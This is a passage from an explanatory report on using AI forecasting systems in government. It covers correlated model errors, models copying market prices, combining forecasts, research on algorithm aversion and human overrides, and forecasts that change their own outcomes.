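Part of every forecast error is luck of this kind. Take events with a true chance of 20 per cent, and two forecasters who each miss that figure by about 10 points, in unrelated ways. The luck contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecaster's own mistakes contribute 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore

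0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94

even though their mistakes have nothing to do with each other.

Luck must account for some of Spiro's 0.77 correlation between the models' errors, but probably not all. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the crowd's whole error was unavoidable luck, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes, so the three would be worth about 1.5 independent models. If some of the crowd's error was avoidable, the correlation would be higher.

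This is still weak evidence about the systems a ministry would buy today. Spiro's models could not read the news, so they all missed the same developments, and that alone could explain much of the remaining correlation. Spiro also compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but took that range from earlier research rather than measuring it on these questions.

### What would be a better measure?

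A better measure would separate errors that models share from errors that match by chance. Multiple-choice tests allow this, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models this way in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would exceed 33 per cent. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

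Buying models from two suppliers does not guarantee independent forecasts. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. Hossain and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On one set of answers, each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Luck is a smaller problem in this study than in Spiro's because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on a future event, but judging answers is a different task from forecasting.

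It is not clear why models share so many errors. Begin and colleagues attribute this to the stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one family of small models, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But when Hossain and colleagues tested a related kind of training on their judges, the correlation fell slightly.

Yes-or-no forecasts have only one wrong answer, so Kim's method doesn't work for them. One alternative is to ignore outcomes and measure how far apart the forecasts are. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, did this for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. This measure isn't affected by luck, but it also can't distinguish two forecasters who are both right from two who are both wrong.

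Another approach splits the difference between two Brier scores into bias, useful information and random noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied it to language models, but only to compare differently trained versions of one model. A study extending it to several commercial AI forecasters, to estimate how much information they share, would come closest to what officials need, but nobody seems to have published one.

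Officials can do some of the checking for shared evidence themselves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that tests of several agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps. AI forecasters list their sources, so an analyst could compare two lists in an afternoon. If both forecasts about the strait depend on one article about insurance rates, the ministry has one piece of evidence and should check that article.

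### Copying market prices

Copying is easiest to see on ForecastBench, the test behind the Forecasting Research Institute's claim of parity. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the prompts for those questions include a recent price. Good Judgment points to the institute's published finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A ministry that already follows the market would learn almost nothing from such a forecast.

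Many models would have scored higher by copying the market price exactly. Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench compared the same models with and without access to prices. They typically scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them, on an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus counts 442 of the 527 entries as significantly worse than the price they were shown, compared with 437 without the correction.

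That description of the test is not quite right, because ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day the forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would fall short of the benchmark and could count among the 442. Dominus gives both comparisons for the 273 entries on the public leaderboard: 88 per cent scored no better than the newer price, and 75 per cent no better than the one shown. Most entries add nothing to the price under either comparison, but probably fewer than 442 failed to beat the price they were shown. It is also less damning that no entry did demonstrably better, since the benchmark was harder than it sounds.

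A close match with the market price does not prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 per cent of questions. But about half of market questions have prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent, where any competent forecaster would give a similar forecast, so Dominus makes no claim about how the entries arrived at their forecasts. The Superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

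An AI forecaster's stated reasons don't settle whether it reached its forecast independently. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. Claude mentioned betting odds in every forecast and Gemini in only 12 per cent, yet each model's probabilities correlated at 0.97 or higher with those implied by the odds. Gemini may have used odds without saying so, or it may have reached similar probabilities from the same facts about the teams.

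The four models picked the same result in 92 per cent of matches, and when they all agreed, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Each model on its own was right 65 to 68 per cent of the time, so their agreement was almost no extra evidence that a pick was correct. None of the models had a better Brier score than the betting market.

The simplest way to prevent copying is to hide the market price from the forecaster. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots for the same reason. Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the main prediction-market sites and compared it with prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was less accurate than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. So combining the market price with a less accurate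 forecast can still improve on the price alone, provided the forecast was made without seeing the price. The questions had already been resolved when the system was tested, though, and any answers that leaked to it would also look like independent information.

A ministry could ask its supplier for two forecasts, one made without access to market prices and one made with it. If the forecast rises from 5 per cent to 12 per cent when the system has access to a market at 12 per cent, officials should not count the second forecast as confirmation of the market.

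### The Financial Times test

A *Financial Times* test shows a possible downside of relying on market prices. The newspaper compared an AI forecasting system, the market and Superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. It ran the AI on past meetings and took steps to withhold information about the outcomes. Good Judgment, which sells the Superforecasters' forecasts, brought the results to a wider public.

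According to Good Judgment, the AI did only as well as the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the AI had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which the Superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* reports that they also beat the market in 2023. Before the September 2025 meeting, which did result in a rate cut, the market put the chance of a cut in the low 90s, the AI's forecast dipped below 90 per cent, and the Superforecasters stayed at 100 per cent.

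That example is less impressive than it sounds. If the market puts the chance of a rate cut at 92 per cent and the cut happens, a forecaster who said 100 per cent beats the market by 0.0064 in squared error. If the cut doesn't happen, the same forecaster does worse than the market by 0.1536, which cancels the gains from 24 successes. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 meetings by July 2026, too few to show whether certainty was justified.

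The finding about the AI's sources doesn't depend on the number of meetings. A finance ministry that already watches futures prices would gain little from a system that starts from those prices and stays near them. The ministry would also get no warning when the market overreacts. Good Judgment says the market overreacted after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, when futures swung towards no further rate rises while the Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

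### When combining forecasts helps

Correlated errors limit how much combining forecasters improves accuracy, but small groups still do better than single systems. Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of one agent on ForecastBench questions and improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In a separate test on market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Averaging runs of the same agent does not remove bias that all the runs share.

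Combining different systems helps too. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot scored −4.51 against the team of professionals, while teams of 2 to 10 bots scored around −2. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually on the same questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, yet the team of ten bots came within 1.25 points of the professionals' team. The bots seem to have gained more from being combined than the professionals did, possibly because the professionals could discuss each question, so their forecasts may already have been similar.

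Simple algebra explains where the gain comes from. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose one system gives 10 per cent and another gives 30, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The average forecast, 20 per cent, has a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.01 lower. This gain would be the same if the event had happened, because it depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. Averaging forecasts that already agree therefore achieves almost nothing. For the two AI forecasts about colds, 7 and 8.8 per cent, the gain is 0.00008.

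A forecaster that differs from the others can be valuable to a team even if it is less accurate alone. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at Mantic, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used Mantic's own trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. Grok was the third most accurate model by itself, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower. On this scale, always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

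The size of these gains is uncertain because the best team was chosen using the same questions it was scored on, and no uncertainty intervals were reported. Grok's independence may also not last. In the World Cup study, Grok and ChatGPT picked the same result in all 104 matches. A ministry that chooses a system for its independence should check that independence again when the model or the subject changes.

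Adding forecasters only for variety can make a group less accurate. Metaculus's bot teams got worse beyond ten members, as weaker bots joined. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of their two datasets, the mixed group's majority vote was the most accurate they tried. On the other, GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves were more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against the mixed group's 91.5.

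A few good systems that use different models and different information are therefore more useful than dozens of similar ones. Some developers already mix models from several companies, and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Mantic supplies its AI with specialist data from behind paywalls. Developers can also create differences on purpose. The survey of forecasting agents cites research in which agents given different evidence avoided following the group and revised their forecasts more substantively than agents given the same evidence.

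### What disagreement tells a decision-maker

When an AI forecast differs from a market price, the price is a clue to which is right. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested AI forecasters against prediction markets, including cases where Claude's forecast was more than 20 percentage points from the price. Claude did better than the market in 81 per cent of the 68 cases where the price was close to 50 per cent, but in only 20 per cent of the 81 cases where it was close to 0 or 100 per cent. These results are from one model in an offline test, but they suggest that officials should take a large disagreement more seriously when the market price is near 50 per cent.

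Small disagreements mean much less when forecasts are near 50 per cent. In the World Cup study, the four models disagreed on only eight matches, splitting three to one each time. All eight matches were close to even, so a difference of a percentage point or two was enough to change a model's pick.

For rare events, though, a difference of a percentage point or two can change the decision. The two AI forecasts for Alexander's AI treaty, 1 and 2.2 per cent, are only 1.2 points apart, but the second is more than twice the first. A city that puts up its flood barriers when the risk reaches 2 per cent would put them up at 2.2 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

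Officials should first check whether the forecasts fall on the same side of their threshold. If a ministry will buy fuel when the chance of a closure is above 7.5 per cent, it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 12 per cent or 25. But if the AI forecaster gives 12 per cent and the ministry's analysts give 2, it needs to know which is closer. Averaging them gives 7 per cent, just below the threshold, but hides the reason for the gap. The analysts may be using a stricter definition of closure, or may not have seen a report that insurers have raised their rates. The ministry can give both forecasters the same wording of the question and each other's evidence, then see which forecast changes.

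Finding out which forecast is right can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the two forecasts are equally likely to be right. The fuel costs 30 million and would save 400 million in a closure. If the ministry acts on the average of 7 per cent, its best choice is not to buy the fuel, at an expected loss of 28 million. If it first finds out which forecast is right, it buys the fuel for 30 million in one case and accepts an expected loss of 8 million in the other, an average of 19 million. Settling the disagreement is therefore worth up to 9 million, so the ministry can afford to put several analysts on it for a week.

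## How people trust, use and override machine forecasts

Even after analysts have settled which forecast is right, a ministry official still has to act on it. The fifth premise of the argument for reliance is that people will give a forecast about as much weight as it deserves. Psychologists tested this long before AI forecasters existed, mostly with simple statistical models, and found that people often give forecasts too little weight. People can also give them too much weight, which is harder to notice.

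### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude. An official trusts a forecasting system if she believes its forecasts are good. The system is trustworthy if its forecasts really are good on the questions she asks. Reliance is behaviour, such as buying fuel because of a forecast.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) shows that people's trust in a model, its trustworthiness and their reliance on it can differ. In its experiments, participants could tie a cash bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five studies, and so more trustworthy. Most participants who said they were equally confident in both still bet on the person, so asking them how much they trusted the model would not have revealed which they would choose.

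People can also rely on methods they say they don't trust. *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of over 6,000 British adults by the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. About 80 per cent said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, but only about 40 per cent said the same of AI forecasts. The Met Office has long used machine learning in parts of its forecasting process, although it doesn't issue forecasts from AI models alone. Many people who doubt AI forecasts therefore already use forecasts that machine learning helped to produce.

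The survey asked about forecasts that AI might produce in future, so low confidence may partly reflect unfamiliarity. It also doesn't show what people would do if an AI forecast warned them of danger. There is some evidence of how people act on existing forecasts. After a red warning for extreme heat in June, the Met Office found that 96 per cent of people in the area knew about the warning and 97 per cent of those said they had acted on it. These self-reports come closer to measuring reliance than a question about confidence does.

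### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

In the first of the five bonus experiments, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers and used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

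People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it usually did better. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Choosing their own forecasts cost them money: in the first study, the model's would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

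The effect also appeared in a task where the model's advantage was much larger. When people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice the size of the model's. The effect was weaker among participants who had seen the model do better, and in one study it was not statistically significant for them. It was significant when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with 1,036 people.

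### Why one miss can outweigh a long record

People expect too much of algorithms to begin with. In the airline task, participants who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting 2, so high expectations can't be the whole explanation.

Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that is true, the model will repeat its errors, while a person may not. This worry is reasonable for a fixed formula but less so for an AI forecaster whose developer replaces the model every few months, although a new version can repeat an old version's mistakes.

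Good forecasts of unlikely events are also easy to miss. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that a forecaster is sound, meaning that events it gives a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. The alternative is that they happen 15 per cent of the time. Then one of these events happens. The odds that the forecaster is sound fall from 9 to

9 × 0.05 / 0.15 = 3

which is a probability of 75 per cent. Officials should be less confident than before, but they should still think the forecaster is probably sound. If the next ten events with 5 per cent forecasts don't happen, the odds recover to

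3 × (0.95 / 0.85)¹⁰ ≈ 9.1

and officials should be about 90 per cent sure again. But the one event that happened was on the front page, and nobody will remember the ten that didn't unless someone kept a list.

Many people will read a forecast of around 30 per cent as "no", so if the event happens they will think the forecast was wrong. But if a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 30 per cent chance, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will happen. If none of 50 such events happened, that would be much stronger evidence of a fault than one of them happening.

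Perfect records can mislead people too, because even a good model should get some forecasts wrong. If a model correctly gives the favourite an 80 per cent chance in each of five close states, the favourite will lose one of them on average. In the 2012 American presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver's model picked the right winner in all 50 states, and many journalists treated this as a triumph for statistical prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that people would be as enthusiastic about algorithms with less perfect results.

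Officials can guard against both reactions by deciding in advance what would count against a forecaster. For example, they could agree to investigate if four or more of the next 20 unrelated events given a 5 per cent chance happen. A sound forecaster would fail that test less than 2 per cent of the time. One whose 5 per cent events happen 15 per cent of the time would fail it only about a third of the time, so passing wouldn't prove much. But officials would no longer be judging the forecaster on one bad week.

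### False alarms

An organisation that acts on low probabilities will have many false alarms even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The city that used Forecaster A put up its flood barriers on 100 days. No flood came on 90 of those days, but this was still the city's cheapest policy, at a total cost of 100. However, any given run of 20 alarms has a 12 per cent chance of passing without a flood, and after that many false alarms the crews may respond more slowly.

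Suppose the crews get tired of false alarms and ignore half of all alarms at random. The city now pays 50 for barriers and expects five unprotected floods at 50 each, for a total of 300. That is three times the original cost, and not much less than the 353 it would have paid with the worse forecaster. A threshold based only on the cost of the barriers and the damage from a flood doesn't account for crews ignoring alarms.

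The size of the effect for AI forecasts seems to be unknown. The bonus experiments suggest that people would lose patience with a machine faster than with a person, but the participants saw errors in numerical estimates, not false alarms about disasters. The strong response to the heat warning is encouraging, but that was a single warning at the highest level, so it provides little evidence of how people respond to repeated false alarms.

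Giving the probability along with the warning might help, because crews who know that nine in ten alarms will be false have less reason to feel misled after a dry day. When the risk is near the threshold for acting, the city could also start with cheaper steps, such as putting the crews on standby.

### When people prefer the machine

People don't always resist algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could change their guess. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

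The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and changes to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, for a score of 0.45. People averaged 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Similar experiments on the popularity of songs and on romantic attraction found the same preference for algorithms. Other researchers, asked by the team to predict the result, expected people to give more weight to human advice.

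Even people who preferred the algorithm gave its advice too little weight. Someone who gets advice from one random person should generally move their own estimate about halfway towards it. The algorithm's advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, so they should have moved much more than halfway.

People may start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them once they see errors, which would reconcile the two sets of experiments. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier bonus experiments, people in the control groups, who had seen no results, chose the model more often than the human. Their own participants also gave their final answers without seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

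People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or someone else's. Most people discount advice from both humans and machines because they are overconfident in their own judgement. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In the bonus experiments, too, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

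Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggestion, that people are more willing to use algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves. This doesn't fit the photograph experiment well, because its participants were trying to win a prize for their own accuracy.

The public may not have a single attitude to machine forecasts. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about equally divided. Many became more inclined to choose the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds. A training course on AI forecasters would probably persuade some officials but not others.

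A ministry's staff may trust machine forecasts less than the general public does. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They discounted the advice too much, though experts sometimes have good reasons to discount a machine's forecast.

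### Letting people adjust the forecast

One way to get people to use a model is to let them change its forecasts a little. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They knew the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and their final forecasts were more accurate as a result.

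People needed very little control over a model's forecasts to be willing to use it. In a later study with 816 people, 71 per cent chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent did when they could adjust them by only 2. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than the limit.

Giving people more freedom to change a model's forecasts did not always improve accuracy. In a study of 1,040 people, some could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. Of this group, 77 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who couldn't change anything. But the group was no more accurate, partly because some people made large changes. People who saw every forecast and could use it however they wanted did better, apparently because they stayed fairly close to the model.

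A ministry that copied this method would have to limit changes in a different way. A limit of 5 percentage points would let an official lower the strait forecast from 12 per cent to 7, which is below the 7.5 per cent threshold for buying fuel. A limit on the odds works better for low probabilities. If officials could raise or lower the odds by a factor of up to 1.25, they could move a forecast of 12 per cent only to between 9.8 and 14.6 per cent.

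Sometimes a large change to the forecast is right, though. If an allied navy has privately told the minister that it will start escorting tankers tomorrow, the AI forecast won't account for this, and a small adjustment won't be enough. A rule could let officials make small changes freely but require written evidence for large ones.

Letting people make small changes to a model's forecasts makes them rely on it more, whether or not the model is good. In these experiments the model forecast better than most participants, so relying on it more helped, but the same method would also make officials more comfortable with a bad model.

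### Do people and AI forecast better together?

The experiments described so far used simple statistical models. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six questions about future events and a language model to consult. One group's model had instructions to follow the habits of Superforecasters. Another group's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a less advanced model that gave no forecasts.

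The two groups with advanced assistants, one good and one deliberately poor, were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. One question strongly affected these figures. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29 per cent, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Surprisingly, even the badly instructed assistant improved people's forecasts. People may have recognised its bad advice and used only the useful parts of its answers. Or the advanced model behind it may still have been better at forecasting than most participants, so they would have improved by following it blindly. The overall result fits both explanations, but only the first would be good news for officials who are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes.

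The experiment also compared people who had a forecasting assistant with people who didn't. The comparison suggests that AI helps people forecast better, but it cannot show that adding a person improves on the AI's own forecasts. The researchers had worried that the assistants would make people's forecasts more alike and so make the crowd's average less accurate, but the data did not consistently support this.

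*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts by language models and people. Twenty models ranked 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would raise. Three investors with MBA training ranked the same projects, and 346 managers compared them in pairs to produce a group ranking. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries, before the outcomes were known.

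The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The correlation was 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' group ranking. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement at the end can put errors back in if a model is already far ahead.

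This is only weak evidence against human involvement. The researchers combined the rankings mathematically afterwards, so nobody saw the model's forecast and decided when to depart from it. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063), so the much smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be chance.

They also identified the best model only after seeing the outcomes. An investor choosing a model beforehand might have picked one of the Claude models, which ranked among the leaders on most common tests but near the bottom of the language models on this one. One reason to combine several forecasts is to protect against choosing a poor model.

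The managers were also much more useful than you would expect from their low correlation. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's top five. Most of the managers' mistakes were in ordering projects that raised little money, which would hardly matter to an investor looking for a big success.

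### How much weight should the human get?

A less accurate person can still improve an AI forecast. Suppose the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes, neither has a consistent bias, and their mean squared errors around the true probability are *h* and *a*. The error of a simple average is

(*a* + *h*) / 4

which is smaller than *a* whenever *h* is less than three times *a*. So an official can be considerably worse than the machine and still help. If the official's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the machine's, perhaps because both read the same news, the limit falls to about 1.7 times.

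An official outside those limits should usually get less weight, but still some. If her squared error is four times the AI's and their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives her forecast 20 per cent of the weight. But officials who override a forecast normally replace it with their own number, which gives that number 100 per cent of the weight.

### When an override helps

An official who overrides a machine forecast has to know when it is wrong, which is a different skill from forecasting well on average. Gemini put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order. If an investor reversed 20 of every 100 of its choices at random, she would correct about 4 mistakes and create about 16 new ones, so the share of correct choices would fall from 79 to 67 per cent.

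If a model is right 79 per cent of the time, an official who overrides some of its choices would have to be 79/21, or about 3.8, times as likely to reverse a wrong choice as a right one just to match the model's accuracy. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to be 19 times as likely. Better models make overriding harder to justify, unless the official has information that the model lacks.

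Officials often have good reasons to override a forecast. They may know about a private negotiation, notice that the system used the wrong definition of a closure, or find that its main source is an article from the previous year. Each of these identifies something specific that the forecast got wrong. A feeling that a forecast of 12 per cent is too high is a much weaker reason, unless the official has a record of such feelings being right.

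It can be hard to tell a good reason for rejecting a forecast from an excuse, as Scott Alexander found when two AI forecasters put the chance of the AI treaty his movement was working towards at only 1 and 2.2 per cent. On Astral Codex Ten he described an "uh oh" moment and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview", but he didn't change his plans.

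His stated reason was that the treaty was probably not the kind of question AI forecasters are good at. He noted that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than Superforecasters had. There is evidence for this, but it is mostly about the technology, whereas a treaty depends on what two governments do. He did not reject the 7 per cent forecast about colds on the same grounds, although that question also concerned the distant future and an untried project. Officials can test such an objection by asking whether they would have made it if they had liked the number.

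Alexander could keep his plans without rejecting the forecast. Under the cost-loss rule, even a 1 per cent chance of success can justify a large expense if success would be valuable enough. Officials may be less tempted to dispute an unwelcome forecast if they remember that a low probability isn't always a reason to give up.

Alexander also thinks that people may believe machines too easily in some cases. If a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11 per cent chance of winning, critics complain that nobody could know the chance so precisely. He expects people to accept the same number from an AI because it matches how they already imagine machines think. They may also be slower to suspect an AI of political bias. This is speculation, but if it is right, an official presenting an AI forecast to ministers should expect some of them to question it too little.

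### Does a human in charge make it safe?

Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wants people to remain responsible for serious decisions that use AI forecasts. According to Harvard Kennedy School, she compared this with the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

Responsibility is a strong argument for having a person make the decision. A minister can explain a decision to parliament and lose her job over it, but an AI forecaster can't do either. Someone also has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and probabilities alone can't settle that.

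But making a person responsible doesn't guarantee better decisions. At the same panel, Kayyem said that disaster managers should judge success by the harm they avoid, so 4,000 deaths count as a success if there could have been 100,000. By that standard, human review of forecasts succeeds only if it reduces harm. If officials mostly overrule warnings that turn out to be right, their review makes people less safe, even if they find it reassuring.

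Review can also become a formality when reviewers have strong reasons to approve forecasts without reading them. Suppose an official has to approve 50 forecasts a day, nearly all of them sound. She doesn't have time to check each one properly, and she would rarely find an error if she did. She is also clearly responsible if she wrongly overrules the system, but if she approves a bad forecast, she can say that she followed procedure.

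It is unclear how often this happens with AI forecasters, but the design of the system seems to matter. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI assistant determined whether people evaluated its advice critically or passed the decision to it. Officials will probably scrutinise a forecast less if they see "12 per cent" above a large approval button than if they are first asked what they think.

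Asking the official for her own forecast first would also let the ministry measure whether review works. She writes down her forecast, sees the machine's, then gives a final number and her reasons for any difference. The weight-on-advice formula measures how far she moved toward the machine's forecast. If she always adopts the machine's forecast, she may not be reviewing it, and if she never moves toward it, the ministry is paying for forecasts she doesn't use.

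Scoring all three numbers after the events resolve will show whether her changes improved the forecasts. Overrides should be rare, so any one official will take a long time to accumulate enough of them to judge, and the ministry will probably have to pool results across a department. It could get quicker answers by occasionally giving reviewers a forecast containing a deliberate error, such as a wrong date or a source about a different strait, and correcting it before anyone acts on it. The share of these errors that reviewers catch directly measures how much protection the review provides.

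### What people learn by making forecasts

Another benefit of writing a forecast first is the thinking it requires, which the columnist Tim Harford argues is part of the value of forecasting. He compares it to having an AI write an essay, where a person may get a good essay but misses the thinking that goes into drafting and revising one. Planning exercises in which experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together can prepare them for surprises even if none of those futures happens.

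Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. He argues this is because good forecasting requires people to see the world as others see it and to admit mistakes. Reading a machine's forecast is unlikely to have the same effect.

These benefits don't make a human forecast more accurate than an AI one, and a ministry with hundreds of questions can't hold a workshop on each. But an official who never makes forecasts will gradually lose the practice she needs to recognise a bad one. The ministry could have its analysts forecast a few dozen of the most important questions each year before seeing the machine's forecasts, and use the AI forecaster for most of the rest.

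## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Acting on a forecast may make it wrong. If the ministry buys fuel because of the 12 per cent forecast, the strait is still about as likely to close, and the fuel only limits the damage. But asking an ally for naval escorts changes the chance of a closure, and publishing the forecast may too. The sixth premise, that using the forecast will not change the outcome, is therefore fairly safe to assume for fuel reserves, flood barriers and insurance. It is false for anything meant to prevent the event, and often for anything the public hears about.

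### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes him, such a prophecy starts with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He illustrated this with an invented bank that is sound until its depositors come to believe it will fail. They all try to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

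A self-defeating forecast makes people act in ways that stop the predicted event from happening. If a traffic service predicts a jam on the coast road, enough drivers may take an inland route to keep the coast road clear.

Whether a public forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a forecast that would have been wrong if kept private can come true when made public. Its accuracy is then better evidence of the forecaster's reputation than of what the forecaster knew.

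### Can a public forecast still be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. Adjusting a forecast for the public's reaction doesn't obviously help, since people will react to the adjusted forecast too.

Suppose a river is rising near a town. A warning can't hold back the water, but the more alarming it is, the more people move out and protect their homes. If the flood service announces a probability *p* of a disaster, the actual probability becomes

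0.8 − 0.6*p*

Without a warning, the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent. If the service announces 80, the chance falls to 32. If it announces 32 instead, fewer people prepare and the chance is 61. But one forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it:

*p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.5

If the service announces 50 per cent, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. A forecast with this property is self-consistent.

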